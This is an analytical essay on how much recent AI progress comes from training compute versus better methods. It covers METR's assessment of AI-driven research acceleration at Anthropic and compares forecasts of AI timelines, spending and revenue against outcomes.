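Researchers compare the contributions of compute and research by measuring how much compute better methods save. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^21, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. This gain multiplies the effect of using more compute, so researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve tenfold while compute grows a hundredfold, compute gets two-thirds of the credit.

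The most direct way to measure the contribution of research is to train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Retraining the whole history of language models would cost far too much, so in 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used statistics instead. From results for hundreds of models, they estimated how much better the later ones did than their size and data would predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives their result as a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Compute grew about ten-million-fold over the decade, so it would account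 for roughly 60 per cent of the progress.

Later models were also bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater scale. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might shrink the estimated total gain about tenfold. Spread over 11 years, that would only lower the yearly gain from 2.5-fold to twofold.

### The case for compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied a similar method to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

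log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to 69 per cent. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the company term measures what one developer consistently does better than others, and the remainder covers what is specific to a single model.

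Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress improved models as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. But the compute used for the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, and that more compute alone could account for all of the improvement there.

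Methods mattered much more for small models. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent (after adjusting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold in about two years. Developers also differed widely. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, the more efficient models got 41 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones.

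Part of these differences may come from how the study counts compute. It multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens, so a small model distilled from a large one looks extremely efficient because the large model's compute isn't counted. A company that is good at distillation could therefore get a high score for "secret sauce" even though it had spent heavily on the large model.

### Anthropic's case for methods

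Kaplan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

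backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic isn't hiding a large second stage of training. But Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Only Anthropic knows how much compute it uses. It also has a commercial reason to look efficient, because it just sold shares to the public. But it supports lowering a proposed regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

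Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress comes to roughly threefold a year, well within the range of twofold to sixfold in other studies. So the conflict with Kaplan is mostly about how fast compute has grown, and the 809-model sample has a serious flaw as a measure of that. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was much stronger than Llama 2 70B, so it can't have been among the early models in the sample. Measuring from Llama 2 70B, a fairly small open-weight model, to GPT-4.5, a huge closed one, greatly exaggerates how fast the real frontier moved.

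The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 also looks too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which works out at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Five thousand times that is about 4 × 10^27, more than four times the highest estimate for any model in Our World in Data's chart. That highest estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is only 47 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If compute grew at most 47-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 while methods improved 7.5-fold, compute accounts for at most two-thirds of the progress.

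GPT-4.5, the sample's best late model, also represents the frontier poorly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out earlier and scores higher on Anthropic's capability index. A study whose latest frontier model is GPT-4.5 will therefore underestimate the contribution of reinforcement learning.

The choice of test seems to matter less. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard maths problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, but compute still explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier.

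A rough calculation for 2026 shows how much the answer depends on the company. It starts from GPT-4 and assumes that methods have improved either twofold or sixfold a year for three and a half years:

| Model | Training compute compared with GPT-4 | Compute's share of progress if methods improve 2× a year | Compute's share if methods improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP | 5× | 40% | 20% |
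| GPT-6 Astra | 47× | 61% | 38% |

Kaplan's claim therefore holds for most Claude models on either assumption, but for OpenAI it holds only if methods have improved by more than about threefold a year. Our World in Data's chart is consistent with this, since the seven models with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, not Anthropic. However, many of the newest leading models have no estimate.

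A research programme can cost far more than a final training run. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its top speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that must have gone on work other than the final training of a few such models, presumably including a great many experiments. Much of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms may therefore have depended on such spending.

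### Inventions that need a big budget

Some inventions are also worth more to a developer with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues discovered this when they tried to work out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its parts, one at a time, with older versions. No single part was worth even a twofold gain. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, all the changes came to only 7.9-fold. (Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, because some of the improvements overlap.)

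When LSTMs and transformers were trained at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the training budgets of 2017 gave a gap of about 77 times.

A little algebra explains how this happens. Suppose the loss above the floor falls with compute C at different rates for the two designs:

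old design: A × C^(−a)

new design: B × C^(−b), where b is larger than a

Setting the two losses equal gives the gain from switching, where C is now the compute that the new design uses and k is a constant:

gain = k × C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20 per cent larger than a, the gain grows as C^0.2. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the measured gain would rise by about a third every year even if researchers invented nothing new.

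Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect for the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. The old balance wasted little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones.

Their extrapolation to 2023 budgets gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to the transformer accounts for 352-fold and the better balance for 3.7-fold, which together make about 1,300-fold, or 88 per cent of the total on a log scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a series of discoveries may therefore have come from the transformer, invented in 2017, becoming more valuable as budgets grew. If so, a company that stopped increasing its compute would also see slower measured progress in methods, and small developers would gain less than large ones from the same published research.

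The extrapolation is very long, because the biggest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The total also leaves out gains from data selection because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates too uncertain, but Patel and Han have since found large gains. The 22,000-fold figure stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the accuracy of the 88 per cent figure depends on the curves used to calculate it.

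In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect barely matters when a company measures its own progress from one year to the next. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tested the new methods at the 2025 budget instead, it might find a 2.5-fold gain.

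Comparing methods a year apart avoids most of the problem, since compute has had little time to grow. But the error compounds, and over five years a gain of 3.3-fold a year comes to about four times as much as a gain of 2.5-fold a year.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

Developing new methods also takes researchers, and AI may be starting to do some of their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

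METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which might mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

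METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure in some detail, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80 per cent.

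In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that its staff survey was too small and too crude to support the company's conclusion. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in its private report, and METR calculated from that report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research.

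Even if the speed-up is real, AI may not have caused it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still updated, argues that Anthropic may have gone through the same acceleration as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models did not speed up in the same way until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

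METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A late start with reinforcement learning would speed up progress once, after which it should continue at a steady rate, while help from AI should make progress keep accelerating, because each new model is a better researcher than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump, but that its unreleased models rule this out. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is a small change to base an accelerating trend on, given the width of METR's interval.

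### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's figures are public but harder to interpret. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, call the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss "a very striking acceleration" and discuss what further data would help explain it. They estimate a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026, excluding OpenAI's latest internal model.

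Under a simple power law, loss can fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute grows at least seven times as fast. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing threefold a year before 2026, it would now have to be growing more than 2,000-fold a year (3^7). Nobody's chips or methods are improving nearly that fast, so OpenAI's pretraining must have been barely improving before 2026, rather than research suddenly going seven times as fast. This supports gw's suggestion that the company had neglected pretraining and then caught up.

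Don't Worry About the Vase mentions another possible cause of the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and the graph would hide some real progress. A list of the training compute behind each model would help separate these possibilities from a real improvement in methods.

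Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had kept rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good result of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

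Both statements could be true if AI had only just begun to make a difference, or if Kavukcuoglu was counting any use of AI in development. The October account deserves more weight because it describes a measured trend. It also shows that a company can use AI for most of its coding without improving its models any faster, if coding was not limiting its progress.

### Labour, chips and sales

Research requires people to think of ideas and chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

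progress = labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. Quadrupling labour with the same research compute multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If research compute also quadruples, progress quadruples. A company would need about 12 times the labour to quadruple progress without more research compute.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so methods have to make up the whole difference. To double the total, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast if compute contributes half as much as they do, and 3 times as fast if it contributes the same amount. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to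 AI.

She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. To double or triple the pace of progress, AI would then have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. She raises this estimate to perhaps ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, which is close, but people may not be good at judging this. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave reasons to suspect that even these answers were too high.

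Code output is easier to measure than productivity, but less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. That is still far below Cotra's figure of ten, although Kwa was writing in July, when the models were weaker.

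Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. When researchers become four times as productive, each extra chip becomes more useful because they have more good experiments to run on it. Under the formula, if the price of chips stays constant, a company should then buy four times as much research compute. The two increases would share the credit 55 to 45, so of the 80 per cent that METR assigned to AI, 44 points would go to AI and 36 to the additional compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not more compute for experiments.

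The weak point is the assumption that the price of compute is constant. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic has had to pay extra for compute at short notice. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, says that AI's share would reach 80 per cent only if the price rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, a very steep rise even in a shortage.

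Anthropic's accounts are a bigger problem for the argument. Extra compute can explain faster progress only if it exceeds what the old trend would have brought. Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year until 2025 and nearly fivefold a year after that, and the share spent on serving customers seems to have fallen only a little. This suggests perhaps 1.4 times as much research compute as the old trend would have given, which by the formula adds only about 16 per cent to the pace of progress. Anthropic might have moved chips from large training runs to experiments, which spending totals wouldn't show, but it would have had to do so on a huge scale to match a fourfold or tenfold gain in labour.

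So most of the speed-up probably did not come from increased spending. That weakens the link between revenue and progress but does not remove it, because AI systems that do research also need chips, and their experiments compete with paying customers for those chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Anthropic also expected to keep buying compute rapidly.

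Whether AI could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement in the AI produces more than enough extra research to achieve the next, and progress accelerates even without new chips. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Suppose research inputs grew 2.5-fold in a year. With Davidson's uncorrected gain of 3.3-fold, r would be about 1.3 (the ratio of the two logarithms). With the corrected gain of 2.5-fold, it would be exactly 1. If the true value of r is close to 1, a correction that he considers small could therefore determine whether progress accelerates. He wants companies to publish the comparisons that would show how large the correction is.

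OpenAI's Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, according to Lorica. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting as though such discoveries will let it use fewer chips. Anthropic has committed to spending much more on compute through 2030. Much of that compute will serve customers, but the company will need their money to pay for the rest.

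## How well have forecasts from economics done?

Anthropic's compute contracts run for years, so they make sense only if the company has forecast its sales correctly. Like Anthropic, anyone who forecasts AI progress from economics has to estimate how much sales and investors will allow developers to spend, how much compute that will buy, how much better the compute will make the models, and how much more customers will pay for better models. That last amount determines what developers can spend in the next round.

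### How errors pass along the chain

A large error in a revenue forecast can lead to a much smaller error in a forecast of capability. Suppose one forecaster expects revenue to double every year for three years, growing 8-fold, and another expects it to quadruple every year, growing 64-fold. If developers spend a fixed share of revenue on compute and prices stay the same, the forecasts for compute also differ by a factor of eight. But many measures of capability follow the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same improvement. On that scale, 8-fold growth is 0.9 powers of ten and 64-fold growth is 1.8, so the second forecaster would expect about twice as much improvement as the first.

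Better methods make the two forecasts more alike. If methods triple the value of each unit of compute every year, they add 1.4 powers of ten to both forecasts over three years, for totals of 2.3 and 3.2. Models in the slower forecast would then reach the faster forecast's three-year level about 14 months late.

Errors grow again when forecasts move from capability to revenue, so a forecast can be nearly right about the models and badly wrong about sales. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold while effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. If revenue always rose that much with each tenfold increase in effective compute, a forecast that was wrong about effective compute by 0.9 powers of ten would be wrong about revenue by a factor of about four. This is only a rough guide, because part of the revenue growth came from wider adoption.

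### Forecasts that start from spending

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, is the best-known forecast of this kind. It forecasts when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. She first guessed how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons with the human brain and with the whole of evolution. Then she estimated how quickly bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better methods would make the training affordable.

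According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. After that, growth would slow as spending approached a cap of 1 per cent of GDP. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

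Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with the record since 2020, using a review by John Crox. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she expected methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and they improved about threefold a year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected, and methods account for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

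A simple formula shows why this mattered so much:

years to wait = powers of ten still needed / powers of ten gained each year

Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in Cotra's model at about twelve powers of ten. Developers would close it in 22 years at growth of 3.6-fold a year, and in 12 years at 10.7-fold. Setting the requirement a thousand times too high would have moved the date by only three years at the faster rate. The strange biological comparisons attracted most of the criticism, but they caused less error than one growth rate, which Cotra had taken largely from a study of image recognition and then lowered. She had warned that she had spent the least time on it.

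The economic forecasts in Bio Anchors held up well but its forecasts about research did not, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to forecast from budgets alone.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model in a report for Open Philanthropy so that AI speeds up research as it takes over more of the work. His model originally gave a date of around 2040. With Crox's corrected growth rates, it gives 2030.

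Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, bases its forecast on a scaling law instead of the brain. As a model's loss approaches the lowest possible value, a judge has to read more of its writing to tell it from a person's. Epoch AI asked how much compute would produce a model whose scientific papers could fool an expert. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge, so a model that fooled a perfect judge for about 106 tokens could fool a person for the whole paper. The figure of 53 came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, with a plausible range of 10 to 290.

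The rest of the model is a multiplication. Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when

A × I × F > T

where A is the improvement in methods, I is the money available for one training run, F is the FLOP that a dollar buys and T is the requirement. Investment can't grow forever in this model, because Epoch AI capped it at a small share of world output.

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median date of 2036 from an early version of the Direct Approach model. Epoch AI then fixed a bug, treated the scaling-law requirement as an upper limit, and revised its growth rates for investment and methods. The median is now 2029, with a 10% chance of a date before 2025 and a 10% chance of one after 2084. Since these changes moved the median by seven years, the model is more useful for seeing which inputs matter than for picking a date.

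Epoch AI's later model, GATE, tries to cover the whole chain. Its compute requirement comes from the same kind of comparison as Bio Anchors. In the model, AI can automate research and other work, and investment responds to the returns from automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, disagreed substantially with its modelling choices and thought the disagreement might come from different views of the evidence.

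| Forecast | Source of the requirement | Median date at first | Median date after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Comparisons with biology | 2050 | 2040 |
| Davidson (2023) | Comparisons with biology | about 2040 | 2030 |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Scaling law | 2036 | 2029 |
| GATE | Comparisons with biology | 2034 | – |

These dates are for slightly different milestones, from AI that transforms the economy to AI that can do any mental work. None of them has arrived, so for now one can only check the inputs.

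Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* avoids this problem by forecasting the inputs themselves. It extends existing trends and concludes that the leading models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, which means fourfold growth every year. Frontier training compute has recently grown more slowly, at least at OpenAI, where it rose about threefold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Five years of threefold growth would bring a 243-fold increase, which is about a quarter of the forecast increase but only 0.6 orders of magnitude short of it.

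The trends in the report are also less plausible together than individually. Epoch AI expected the installed stock of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, and a frontier training run used about 2.5 per cent of that stock while it was under way. If training compute grew 1,000-fold by 2030 and the stock only 64-fold, a single run would tie up almost 40 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, unless it lasted longer. This is possible, but customers would be competing for the same chips.

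### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much slower growth in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of current methods, A:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

yearly change in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

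Here λ is how strongly progress responds to experiments, and β is how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

(Growth here means growth in the logarithm, so doubling every year counts as twice as fast as doubling every two years.) If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, they both grow at the same rate as the total. Then

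growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates, so s must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The two steady trends can't show that compute caused the progress, because any two quantities that grow steadily have a constant ratio between their growth rates, so the causal claim comes from the assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in size. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four powers of ten. It was about 0.45 per cent longer for each 1 per cent increase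 in compute. The gains showed signs of shrinking for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections, in which its compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A model that succeeds on month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need fall in the slow period. If the gains from compute shrink with size, even 50 per cent success on week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

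Adding researchers to the formula changes the result little. By a rough calculation, halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

The slowdown hasn't started, so nobody can check these delays yet, but the formula has already underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. The horizon doubled every seven months in the data behind the formula, but by May 2026 it was doubling every three months, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026). Because research compute and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate at OpenAI, the formula could explain the faster pace only if research compute grew about 16-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown less than fivefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues had said that their model would work only while compute, rather than labour, limited research,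 and that condition may no longer hold now that AI assists with research.

### Extrapolating revenue

A much simpler forecast leaves out the technology and extends the revenue curve until AI makes up most of the world economy. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolated from frontier AI revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

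That is 5,000-fold growth, and the date depends heavily on how long the pace lasts:

| Assumption about growth | Year when revenue reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year | 2031 |
| 3-fold a year | 2033 |
| 2-fold a year | 2038 |
| Starts at 4.1-fold, then the growth rate falls by a third with each doubling | about 2095 |

The last row follows the usual pattern for fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Josh You quotes that figure in the comments on Schubert's essay and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had not followed the pattern. Ege Erdil's case for a slower future relies on a similar decline.

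Schubert thinks revenue is the most direct evidence that AI will become a large part of the economy within a decade. He argues that it requires no theory about brains or benchmarks, and that customers who use AI every day are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth to slow dramatically. Yarrow Bouchard replied that a trend is useless without an explanation of its cause, and mentioned a joke graph in The Economist that extrapolated the number of blades on a razor.

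Bouchard is right that the curve alone can't show when it will bend. The commercial loop is a plausible cause, but nobody has measured its elasticity well, so the extrapolation relies on the same uncertain number as the more complicated models.

Forecasts extrapolated from short periods of fast growth are especially bad. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue tripled in a single quarter. Three more quarters like it would have brought the company's revenue to $800 billion a year by December, an outcome that was dismissed at the time as stupid to expect. By late November its run rate was $81 billion a year.

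### What interest rates can show

Bond prices offer a forecast that doesn't require anyone to model AI. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would then want a higher return. A standard formula for the case without extinction is

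r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, growth of 2 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth ten times as fast would give 21 per cent. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 per cent at the time, so the three economists concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years.

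A bond price averages over everything that might happen, though, so rates are a blunt instrument for detecting a mere possibility. Suppose investors give a probability q that a payment in T years will be worth almost nothing to them, because everyone will be either rich or dead. The interest rate then rises by

−ln(1 − q) / T

A belief that AI has a 20 per cent chance of transforming the world within 30 years adds only 0.7 percentage points to long-term real interest rates, and a belief in a 50 per cent chance adds 2.3. American long-term real rates rose by more than two points between the end of 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation. Movements of that size could easily hide a 0.7-point effect.

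In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined long-term bond yields in the days around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell, though they would be expected to rise if each release had persuaded investors that a boom or a catastrophe was more likely.

Interest rates are also a poor guide to the pace of progress in language models, because they depend on how fast people expect consumption to grow. AI has improved a great deal since January 2023 without a large effect on GDP. Investors who had foreseen that progress might still have been right to leave long-term rates where they were.

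### The record on spending

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting events such as elections and wars, to join a long tournament on threats to humanity. Some questions matched Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, compared with Cotra's $1 billion for 2025.

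Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of 2023 already cost about $61 million. In early 2026, a frontier run cost about $500 million in compute, which is half of what Cotra forecast and 14 times what the superforecasters did. The superforecasters were forecasting for a date one year earlier than hers, but they answered two years after she did, so they had more recent information.

The forecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050. Hadshar explains that many of them estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Between 2023 and early 2026, spending doubled about once a year, faster than either they or Cotra expected. Cotra's estimate of the amount spent was still close because she had assumed a high starting point.

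Extrapolating past trends would not have settled the argument. Epoch AI's estimates of past growth in the cost of large training runs ranged from 26 to 151 per cent a year. Starting from GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, those rates give a cost of between $12 million and $183 million in 2024. Both the superforecasters' answer and the true cost of the 2023 run fall within that range.

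Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model moves her median date from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they forecast low spending. They forecast progress in methods more accurately than she did, expecting the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, though the comparison is loose because their question was about image recognition. They also doubted the model's dates. With their inputs, it gives about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75 per cent.

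The cost of the largest training run may also be becoming a worse measure of spending. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in February 2026 that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier, though they were very unsure. Companies' total spending on compute kept growing fast over that year, with more of it going to experiments and serving customers.

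### The record on revenue

Forecasters have mostly expected too little revenue. In a survey that AI Digest opened in December 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Even so, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the group's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

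An out-of-date starting point caused some of the error. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion starting from $6.4 billion. The two- to threefold trend that many respondents mentioned would have given $13 billion to $19 billion. Actual growth was 4.8-fold, faster than any reasonable reading of the past trend.

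In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores a wider set of forecasts over 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

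| Forecast | For | Forecast revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey (three companies) | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* (OpenAI) | End of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* (largest company) | September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Superforecasters (OpenAI and Anthropic) | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $131–151 billion by late November |
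| Todd (frontier companies) | End of 2026 | $225 billion | $131–151 billion by late November |

Todd's own forecast is the exception, and will probably turn out too high, although he says it is still within his range of uncertainty.

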